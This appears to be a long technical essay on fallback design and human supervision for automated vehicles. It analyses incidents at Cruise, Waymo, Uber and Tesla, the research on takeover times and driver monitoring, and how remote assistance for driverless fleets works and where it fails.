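The robotaxi could have avoided the first impact only by braking the moment she landed. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided it. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, criticizes what the robotaxi did before then. It had accelerated while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would clear the lane in time, and it did not treat a collision a few feet away as a warning.

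The second movement is the more important failure for fallback design. After detecting an impact, the software chose between an emergency stop and a pull-over partly based on which side of the vehicle had been hit, which it inferred from the positions of tracked objects just before the impact. Only the woman's raised leg was in view of the relevant lidar sensors, and the last track put her beside the vehicle. The software therefore recorded a side impact, for which the set response was to move to the outermost lane and stop. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but the software did not recognize this because of an error in its map, so the vehicle started moving again to find the edge of the road.

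The software's error was about position. It already treated any object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so better recognition of pedestrians would not have changed the choice. The monitor that finally stopped the robotaxi did not check for people. It detected that one rear wheel was not turning in step with the others and treated this as a vehicle fault. According to Koopman, the robotaxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

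Koopman argues that after a collision a vehicle should not move until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it, and that a brief wait for remote assistance is worth the disruption. The robotaxi waited a twentieth of a second before it began pulling over, and it was already moving when remote assistants connected, within five seconds of the impact. Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier Cruise vehicles for blocking streets encouraged this haste.

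The case for waiting is strong on a street with a 25 mph limit. Suppose moving with a person trapped underneath is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane until somebody has checked. The vehicle should then move only if it is more than 99.99% certain that nobody is there, and software that has just lost track of a pedestrian cannot be that certain. The case for waiting could be weaker on a motorway at night, because waiting there puts other people in danger.

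On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the company had not disclosed the second movement. The law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to show officials the full video but had not pointed out the dragging, and that poor internet connections had probably disrupted the video. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed it so that a robotaxi would stay where it was in the same situation. The company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 to 100 million miles. If 950 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, that rate would mean between one such collision every two years and nearly five a year.

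### Waymo and the flooded road

A Waymo robotaxi correctly detected a hazard but did too little about it, unlike Cruise's vehicle, which misread its situation and did too much. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the robotaxi was travelling with nobody on board on 20 April 2026 when it came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going. The water was too deep to cross. Waymo described the defect as a tendency, on faster roads, to slow but not stop for such water, and warned that a vehicle entering it could lose control.

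Slowing down was a sensible first step because it gave the robotaxi time to examine the water. But it also needed a point at which it would stop if the depth was still uncertain. From 40 mph, a gentle stop takes about 80 metres. In Simplex terms, the last recoverable state is the last one from which the vehicle can still stop short of the water. If the depth is still uncertain there, the system should take control from the planner. A lower speed moves that point closer to the water but does not remove the need for it.

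On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the approved operating conditions for all 3,791 affected vehicles, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where floods were likely. This interim remedy did not change the response. Four days later Waymo's safety board decided on a recall, and the company was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

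This is a good use of a domain limit, because changing a map takes hours, while changing how a vehicle judges water takes months of development and testing. But the limit works only for floods that somebody can anticipate. If a water main burst on a dry day, the vehicle would still rely on its old response.

Stopping for water can cause problems too. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars stalled in traffic after heavy rain in November 2026. Robotaxis had already stalled in San Francisco during a power outage. Blocking a street is usually better than driving into deep water, but less so if an ambulance is behind the car. The makers of a fleet have to consider what happens when the same tripwire stops many vehicles at once.

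### Planning the fallback before the vehicle

Recent research treats the fallback as an early design decision. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) point out that how much spare equipment a vehicle needs depends on the fallback as well as the fault. If the shuttle must finish its trip after losing a lidar, other sensors have to cover the same directions for the rest of the journey, but if it only has to stop, they need to cover much less, for a few seconds.

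Ferreira and Fallahi tested this approach on an invented Level 4 vehicle, rejecting any design that could not meet its safety requirements after a fault and comparing costs only among the rest. Removing parts alone saved little. Moving sensors and merging functions gave them more options, and the best design cut the modelled lifetime cost by 5.55%. The figures are illustrative, so the saving is weak evidence about real vehicles. The method is more useful because it does not let a lower price make up for a missing fallback. Their review also cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, who found that the timing and style of a minimal risk manoeuvre affect how safely it ends.

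Brettin and colleagues propose limiting the operating domain for remote operation to places where the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, using a separate system built for that purpose. They consider an automated vehicle that reaches roadworks outside its ODD and gets help from a remote operator, but loses the connection halfway through. The operator can no longer control the vehicle, and its automated driving system (ADS) was not designed for that place, so nothing on board can be relied on to stop it safely. The standard ISO 23793-1 instead makes the manoeuvre a function of the ADS. A separate system costs more, but it is less likely to be affected by the failure that made the manoeuvre necessary, which is also the reasoning behind Simplex.

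### When the vehicle does not know it has left

These responses begin only if the vehicle detects that it has left its domain. Waymo's robotaxis may have failed to do so when they entered motorway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that vehicles drove past ramp closure signs. In November 2026 the company announced another recall over closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. Whether or not Waymo's written ODD mentions closed lanes, the vehicles entered areas they should not have and did not stop in response.

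The shuttle's makers can reduce this risk by requiring regular confirmation that the shuttle is still inside its domain, and having it slow down when that confirmation fails to arrive, rather than letting it drive until a monitor reports an exit. If the rain sensor stopped sending data, the shuttle would treat that as a possible storm. This approach catches broken monitors and missing data but causes more needless stops, and it does not catch a monitor that reports the wrong thing with high confidence.

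The makers have two further defences for those cases. They can monitor the effects of a problem as well as its causes, since unexpected wheel slip or resistance may reveal a problem that the sensors have not identified, as it did in San Francisco. They can also keep the shuttle's normal speed low enough to limit the harm from an undetected exit. At 30 km/h, the shuttle has about a third of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h.

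## Supervision by a person in the vehicle

When a monitor misses a domain exit, a person in the vehicle may still notice it. A driver can see smoke or a flagman through the windscreen even if the perception software has not recognised them. This helps only if the person is looking and has time to act.

### Three jobs that look alike

| | Level 2 driver | Level 3 user | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
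| Must watch the road? | Always | No | Always |
| What prompts action | The driver's own judgement | A request from the vehicle | The safety driver's own judgement |
| Time to act | Whatever the hazard leaves | Usually ten seconds under UN Regulation 157, less after a severe failure | Whatever the hazard leaves |
| Training and oversight | An ordinary licence, and whatever monitoring the car has | The same | An employer can train, schedule and check the person |

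A Level 2 driver and a safety driver do nearly the same work, but the safety driver is paid and supervises a system that its developers expect to fail. A Level 3 user, by contrast, is allowed to be reading when the request to take over comes, and must then work out what is happening before doing anything useful.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why these jobs are hard predates automated cars. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about chemical and power plants, where operators watched automatic controls and stepped in when something went wrong. Bainbridge observed that designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are watching for rare faults and taking over during one.

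People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, in which volunteers watched a pointer step round a dial and reported the occasional double step. She concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is a little too strong, since Mackworth's volunteers missed more signals over time but still caught most of them. But a supervisor who catches most faults may not be good enough for a safety system.

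Taking over is also hard because manual skill fades without practice, so an operator who has spent a year watching may be a beginner again. Operators must know the current state of the process as well, and manual operators in some plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it. An operator who must act at once has very little information, and conditions are probably unusual because something has just gone wrong.

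If the machine does the job because it decides faster and better than a person, the person supervising it cannot check its decisions in real time. Bainbridge called such checking an "impossible task". An alarm can help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

She suggested remedies such as a period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic systems that fail obviously instead of hiding a growing fault. For failures that unfold within seconds, she said the response must be automatic and reliable, and that if nobody can build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields three decades later and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

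A car is a harder case than most of her plants in one respect, because a driver has seconds to diagnose a fault while a plant operator often has minutes. But a town street gives a driver more to look at than a control panel does, and nearly every adult driver has years of manual practice to fall back on. Drivers may have less of that practice as people start to learn on cars that mostly drive themselves.

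### How long people take to take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest review of takeover times. It covers 129 experiments in which people had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals until an alert or a hazard required them to act. Takeover time runs from that moment until the person brakes, steers or presses a button. The experiments gave 520 average times from 4,556 participants, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

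The shortest times came from tasks like braking at a conspicuous red stop sign, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment to find out why the times differed.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device instead of having free hands | +1.33 s |
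| Eyes closed instead of alert (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Surrounding traffic instead of none (few studies) | +0.49 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free instead of nothing | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound instead of by light alone (few studies) | −1.41 s |

People given a longer warning use the extra time to check their mirrors and settle into the seat, so the first row does not mean that long warnings are harmful. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue against treating a short takeover time as a design target, and would prefer sensors with a longer range.

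The second row matters for Level 3 because the car can switch off its own displays when it requests a takeover, but the driver still has to put down a handheld phone. Zhang and colleagues recommend prohibiting handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible. A later meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, sorts non-driving tasks by their visual, auditory, manual and mental demands. Typing a message involves at least three of these at once.

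Age made no consistent difference, although reactions slow with age. Older drivers may take over promptly out of caution or because they get less absorbed in other activities.

### Why the mean is the wrong number

A designer who allowed 2.72 seconds would leave a large share of drivers without enough time. Takeover times cluster at the short end, with a long tail of slow responses, and it is these slow responses that lead to crashes.

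A rough calculation gives an idea of its length. In the experiments that reported both figures, the mean was typically 1.123 times the median. Suppose individual times follow a log-normal curve, a common choice for reaction times, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The mean divided by the median is then e^(σ²/2), so

σ = √(2 ln 1.123) = 0.48

and the median is 2.72 / 1.123 = 2.42 seconds. The time within which a given share of drivers has taken over is 2.42 × e^(σ*z*), where *z* is the number of standard deviations for that share (1.64 for 95%, for example).

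| Share of drivers who have taken over | Time | Distance at 105 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (at the mean) | 2.7 s | 79 m |
| 95% | 5.3 s | 156 m |
| 99% | 7.4 s | 217 m |
| 99.9% | 10.7 s | 313 m |
| 99.999% | 18.9 s | 551 m |

The designer must allow nearly three times the mean response time to cover 99 drivers in 100. The last row is a guess about the shape of the curve, because the experiments had only a few thousand participants in total. On these figures, about one driver in 600 would not have responded after the ten seconds in the UN regulation. In a fleet that issued 100,000 requests a month, vehicles would have to stop by themselves about 160 times a month.

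Drivers probably do worse on real roads, for reasons that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Some participants never reacted, and the reported means leave them out. If one driver in 100 is asleep, the mean stays at 2.72 seconds, but no time budget covers more than 99% of drivers. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, and people respond about a second faster the second time. An owner whose car has not requested a takeover for months is more like a first-time participant. Nearly all the experiments also took place in simulators, where participants were in no physical danger.

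In several experiments, some drivers responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently. A driver who puts a hand on the wheel after two seconds may be recorded as having taken over, even if they have not yet seen the lorry in the next lane. Two of the narrative reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise are consistent with allowing more time. According to one, less than seven seconds is insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and according to the other, ten seconds is adequate. Even ten seconds is defensible only because the car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond.

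### Tempe, Arizona, 18 March 2018

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs, second by second, the death of a pedestrian in Tempe. At 9:58 p.m., a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system was driving itself at about 45 mph on a dry, lit road. A safety driver, whom Uber called an operator, was in the vehicle. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, and the SUV hit and killed her.

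| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The class changes repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 s | The class changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 s | The class is "other" again, partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer round |
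| 1.2 s | The class is "bicycle", fully in the car's path, and steering round is no longer possible |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | An alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The ADS first detected her when the car was roughly 108 metres from the point of impact, and it could have stopped in about 41 metres within Uber's own limits on braking. But each time the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. Without that record it could not work out her direction of travel, so it treated her as standing still or moving along the next lane. It never classed her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

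When the software recognised an emergency, two design rules restricted braking. The first was a one-second pause, called action suppression, whenever the situation needed braking that was harder than 7 m/s² or began very abruptly. During the pause the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. Uber explained that it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause is a persistence check, like waiting for a second reading from a rain sensor. The car covered about 19 metres in that second.

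The second rule applied after the pause. If maximum permitted braking could still prevent the collision, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The operator was supposed to handle that case, but got the alert a fifth of a second before impact.

Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever the ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17, mostly because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and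 came from the manufacturer, so the result probably overstates the system's effectiveness.

### What the operator was doing

Uber's procedures required operators to watch the road, keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and report odd behaviour on a tablet. Phone records showed that this operator was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

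The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

Her complacency is easy to understand, because she had completed that 11-mile loop 73 times with the ADS driving, about 800 miles in all, and Uber's fleet had driven it some 50,000 times. Yet the half-hour limit from the vigilance experiments does not explain the crash very well, since her longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came only about 15 minutes into the trip. She had found something else to do rather than slowly tiring of watching the road, and nothing in the car warned her about it.

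Uber could have noticed the operator's inattention, because a camera recorded her face throughout the drive, but the company rarely reviewed such recordings. It had also removed the second operator from its test cars after a new tablet interface made the work simpler. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention live and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

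By Bainbridge's standard, Uber was wrong to rely on the person in the vehicle to handle this failure. The hazard became an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which is less time than people need even to put a hand on the wheel. An automatic system had to handle it, but Uber had held back one such system and disconnected another.

### Watching the watcher

With driver monitoring, the car also checks the driver. The older method measures steering torque. A sensor in the steering column detects the small twists that hands apply to the wheel, and the car warns the driver if it detects none for a set time. The system can only infer attention from these twists. A driver who holds the wheel very still gets needless warnings, while a weight hung on the rim can pass for a hand. AgriNews (2023) reported that some Tesla drivers found the company's hands-on-wheel check easy to fool. Bainbridge had noticed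 the same weakness in plants that made operators keep a written log to hold their attention. People can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as they can tug a wheel without looking up.

A gaze monitor uses a camera, usually with infrared light so that it works at night. Software locates the head and eyes, estimates where the driver is looking, and adds up the time spent looking away from the road. Dark glasses or a covered lens can defeat it. It also cannot detect whether a driver who is facing forwards is thinking about the road. Ford's BlueCruise monitors the driver's face, but the distracted driver in San Antonio still hit a stationary car.

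Like any tripwire, both methods need a threshold and a response. Drivers have to glance at mirrors and instruments, so a one-second limit on looking away from the road would trigger frequent warnings. Most systems therefore escalate from a light to a sound, then slow the car or switch off the automation. Some also temporarily lock out repeat offenders.

The Tempe timings suggest that most of the safety benefit comes from the lockout. If a monitor had warned the operator after three seconds of looking down, the final warning would have come three seconds before impact. The average takeover time in urgent situations was 2.25 seconds in the meta-analysis, which would have left her 0.75 seconds to brake, enough to slow the car by about 12 mph. But seven of her downward glances in the last three minutes lasted three seconds or more. A rule that ended the trip at the third of these glances would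 have taken the car off the road before it reached the pedestrian.

Testers can evaluate a monitor on a track by acting out inattention, with hands off the wheel, eyes down or the camera covered, and timing the warnings. These tests show whether the equipment reacts, but not whether drivers then pay attention. As the Autopilot recall shows, a monitor can react without keeping drivers attentive. Finding out whether it does takes records from real journeys: how often people look away, how soon they look back after a warning, and how many crashes occur per mile with and without the monitor.

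### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) closed an investigation that began in 2021. The agency analysed 956 reported crashes and set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. The remaining 467 fell into three groups.

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The car's front hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
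| The car left the road in low grip, such as on a wet surface | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had switched off the steering by accident | 111 |

The last group involves mode confusion, in which a person misjudges what the machine is doing. A driver who nudged the wheel could cancel Autosteer but leave the cruise control on, so the car held its speed while nobody was steering.

NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse played an apparent role. It concluded that Autopilot, more than other makers' systems, combined weak checks on the driver with driving that encouraged confidence. The counts show a regular pattern in how supervision failed. In 211 crashes, the hazard was visible and the driver had time to respond. The counts don't show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it, because they don't include the miles driven without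 a crash.

Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023, for just over 2 million cars. It agreed that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and sent out a software update with five parts. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists them:

- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, after which an accidental override of the steering also cancels the cruise control,
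- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the motorway,
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on,
- a one-week suspension for repeated inattention,
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in two models.

The suspension is lenient. An escalated alert or frequent warnings can result in a strike, three strikes shut Autopilot off, and the suspension follows three or five such shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available. A driver can therefore collect at least nine strikes before losing the system for a week. The second change also leaves Autopilot available on roads with junctions, which Tesla and the NTSB had long disagreed about.

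The agency closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day to find out whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes, including all three of the earlier types, in cars that already had the update. In a track test with the cabin camera covered, the agency's engineers found no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began. The single-pull option, the remedy for mode confusion, was off by default in recalled cars. Owners had to turn it on in a menu and could switch it off again while driving.

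Two million cars will have some crashes whatever their software does, so twenty crashes in four months do not prove that the update failed. To judge its effect, the agency needs the number of miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update. It requested those figures week by week in its letter to Tesla, along with counts of warnings, strikes and suspensions.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, as updated. This figure measures delivery of the software, not how drivers use it. As of early December 2026, the inquiry appears to be still open, and there appears to have been no further recall.

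### Austin: from a monitor in the car to no controls

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 using Model Y cars with an employee on board, usually in the front passenger seat. In January 2026 it began running some of the cars without an employee. On 3 September 2026 it began carrying paying passengers in a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. A passenger in a Model Y without an employee could in principle climb into the driver's seat, but a Cybercab has no driving controls to take over, so any human help has to come from Tesla's remote operators.

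Removing the controls is not reckless in itself, because a person who is rarely needed and seldom ready offers limited protection, and a developer who cannot count on one has to build a fallback that works alone. But it raises the standard the ADS must meet, because a Cybercab has no driver to warn when visibility is poor. NHTSA's open investigation into poor visibility concerns a system that should have warned its driver sooner.

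Little of the official record so far deals with how well the cars drive. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), opened on the day of the launch, is an audit of how Tesla concluded that the Cybercab meets the federal vehicle standards, including whether it treated some of them as inapplicable. It covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, but its result will not show whether they drive well. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, contrasts Tesla with Amazon's Zoox, which asked for an exemption for its own robotaxi without a steering wheel and received one in July. Stan adds that American carmakers normally certify their own vehicles, and that NHTSA has already proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only a computer can drive.

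The other file does concern driving, but its evidence is slight. In September a member of the public asked NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Y and Cybercab, for speeding in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries, and the agency is still deciding whether to grant the request.

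The Austin monitors could have provided better evidence than either file. Each time one of them stopped a car, Tesla could have replayed the scene in simulation to find out what the ADS would have done alone. The number of interventions per mile that prevented a collision would show how much protection Tesla lost when it removed the monitors.

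## Supervision from a distance

Most remote staff who help vehicles like the Cybercab are only allowed to give advice, but Tesla's may also take control.

### How a request runs

Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from letters that seven American developers sent to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts in February and March 2026, after he asked how their remote staff operate. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, wrote that a lorry that meets an unusual road closure sends a request to a specialist, who offers information or advice. The lorry acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

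Waymo set out its own procedure in its reply to Markey and in an earlier explainer, Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024):

1. The ADS comes upon something ambiguous, such as traffic cones in an odd pattern, and sends a question. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software assigns the question to a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at live pictures from the exterior cameras and at a 3D model of what the ADS has detected, and can rewind the pictures.
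4. The agent answers with a fact (which lane the cones close), a lane to use or a path to consider.
5. The ADS compares the answer with the current scene, then uses it, delays it or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to a pool and waits for a question from another vehicle.

Remote agents answer a vehicle's request for help within seconds on average. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases, the automated driving system resolves the situation before an answer arrives. In one case published by Waymo, an agent proposed a path, but the vehicle held back because a cyclist was about to enter it. If the agent's answer doesn't help, a roadside crew may have to fetch the vehicle.

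At Motional, another robotaxi developer, the vehicle stops and sends a question with a proposed plan, and the agent approves the plan or suggests a different one. About 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 only about 6% did, because the software had got better at driving around them. These percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions fell, but they suggest that people increasingly get the cases that engineers have not worked out how to automate, as Bainbridge observed in chemical plants.

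Remote agents avoid another of Bainbridge's problems, having to watch an uneventful road for hours, because they only need to look when a vehicle requests help. But they start each task having missed what led up to it, on a street they may never have seen. And since Waymo's agents don't watch vehicles between requests, no agent notices when a vehicle fails to request help it needs.

Waymo designed its collision alerts to reach an agent in about a tenth of a second, but the vehicle pulls over whether or not the agent confirms a collision. After the Cruise crash, Koopman recommended that vehicles make sure nobody is underneath before pulling over. Waymo does not explain in its reply how its vehicles do this.

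### Driving from a desk

Tesla told Markey that its remote operators may drive a car as a last resort. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph.

Those limits make sense because of latency, the time that data take to travel between the vehicle and the operator. A remote driver sees the street as it was a moment ago, and each command takes another moment to reach the vehicle. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 8.8 metres at 105 km/h, before the driver has begun to react.

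Low speed limits the damage from a mistake but does not prevent one. According to Electrek (2026), three Tesla robotaxis have crashed with a remote operator in control. In July 2025 an operator took over a car that would not move forward, and drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 an operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. The third crash was in Houston. The operators may have misjudged distances on a screen, since latency alone does not easily explain a collision with a stationary fence. The January takeover also does not seem to have been a "last resort", since the employee in the car had only asked for help with navigation. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate for remote driving, because the company has not published how often its operators drive.

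Remote driving is useful because it can move a stopped vehicle without needing someone at the scene to drive it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a shooting scene in Austin where a police officer had to climb into a Waymo vehicle and drive it out of the way. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that it doesn't have to wait for a first responder or a field crew.

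Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It does have a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a vehicle stopped on a fast road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, agents had used it only in training. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that the company has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", although they are not full teleoperators. That description seems fair for the agents who decide whether a stationary car may set off, even though they don't use a steering wheel.

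### Advice or control?

Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, suspect that developers often choose remote assistance because it is easier to build. They would instead list the situations in the operational design domain that the automated driving system cannot handle alone, then ask which kind of help resolves each one. Their example is a driverless lorry that travels between depots, mainly on motorways.

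| Situation | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks or a crash scene | Works, but the lorry must stop first | Better, because the driver can take the lorry through |
| Several miles without lane markings | Unsuitable, because the ADS still has to drive | Suitable |
| Sudden movement by another road user | Too slow | Usually too slow |
| Heavy rain, snow or fog | Useful for changing the route in advance | Better once the lorry is in it, though the cameras suffer too |
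| Toll or weigh station | Enough | More than the task needs |
| Weak mobile network | Tolerates delays and short dropouts | Unreliable |

The comparison is useful, but it rests on reasoning rather than measurements, and Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving. The case for remote driving is weakest on fast roads. To avoid stopping at motorway roadworks, the lorry would have to hand over control while moving at speed, when it travels farthest during any delay caused by latency. Hans and Walter do not settle when such a handover is safe.

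The shuttle's makers have an easier choice because the shuttle can usually stop for a few seconds in a town centre without much danger. Remote assistance therefore covers most of its needs. A 300-metre diversion along an unmapped street would be an exception. A remote driver could take the shuttle through in just over a minute at 10 mph, provided it could still stop safely by itself if the connection failed.

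### What the companies disclosed and what they withheld

Waymo's *Advice, not control*, published on 17 February 2026, gave the first useful staffing figures. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. Median one-way latency was 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Waymo told Markey that about half of its agents work in the Philippines.

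All seven companies refused to say how often people help their vehicles. Markey treats this as his report's main finding and argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo replied that the figure is a trade secret and that the raw number of requests reveals little because the ADS resolves most of them itself.

Waymo's other figures allow only a rough upper limit on how often agents answer requests. If each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, 70 agents can answer at most 1.4 million a week. The fleet drives about 4 million miles and makes about 400,000 trips a week, so agents could be answering as often as once every 3 miles, or several times per trip. If they are busy for only a tenth of their time, they answer about once every 28 miles, or once every three trips.

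Even the true number would be a weak measure of safety by itself. A vehicle that often requests help and waits in a safe place may be safer than one that never requests it. Regulators would learn more from the share of answers that change the vehicle's behavior and the share that are wrong. Markey asked the companies how often human input changes the driving plan, and they withheld that too.

His criticism of latency is weaker. The report notes that Waymo's overseas latency is two-thirds higher than its domestic latency, and warns that milliseconds count when a vehicle is suddenly in danger. But an extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a full response takes several seconds. That response time also means remote advice cannot prevent an imminent collision, even if the agent is nearby. Waymo says it leaves collision avoidance to the ADS, which is the only workable design.

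The point about driving licences is stronger. Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold Philippine licences, and although the company trains them on American road rules, an American licence would be independent evidence that they know those rules. On the basis of one incident in Austin, Markey's report also questions the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

### Austin, 12 January 2026

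The incident happened about eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the software fix for its school bus recall. According to NTSB's preliminary account, it happened at 7:55 on a clear, dry morning. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo vehicle approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

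The vehicle then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and nobody was hurt.

So the human check reversed the vehicle's correct decision. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Markey's report raises two possibilities, that the agent lacked an American licence and that a slow connection delivered outdated information. The first seems unlikely for an agent in Michigan. Ordinary latency is also unlikely, because a quarter of a second makes no difference when a bus is standing still with its lights flashing. The agent may have misread the scene. Four other vehicles had already driven past the bus, which could have made it look as if traffic was free to go.

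The ADS may have accepted the answer because it had too little information to check it. Waymo's software can reject a path that a cyclist is about to enter because it detects the cyclist itself, but it sends an agent a question when its own data leave the answer uncertain. The companies' assurance is therefore more believable for advice that would cause a collision than for a wrong answer about what a signal means.

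An ADS could treat an answer as evidence to combine with what it has already detected. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%

which is far too high when children may be crossing. A second "No" from another agent would reduce it to 0.4% if the two agents' errors were independent, although two people looking at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake. One sensible rule would require a single answer to keep the vehicle waiting but two matching answers to let it go. The second answer would usually cost only a few seconds.

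Waymo judges its agents on both correctness and handling time. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain. This strict rule does not undo what a vehicle has already done based on the wrong answer. Measuring handling time may also encourage agents to rush questions that need more thought.

### Seventy agents and one power cut

Asking two agents would also double the work for each such question, and all the vehicles share the same agents. If a request again takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can clear 140 a minute. On an ordinary day, each of the 3,000 vehicles might send one request an hour, or 50 a minute in total, which would keep the agents busy about a third of the time. Because the vehicles run into difficulty independently, the number of requests would vary by only about 7 (the square root of 50) from one minute to the next and would almost never reach 80.

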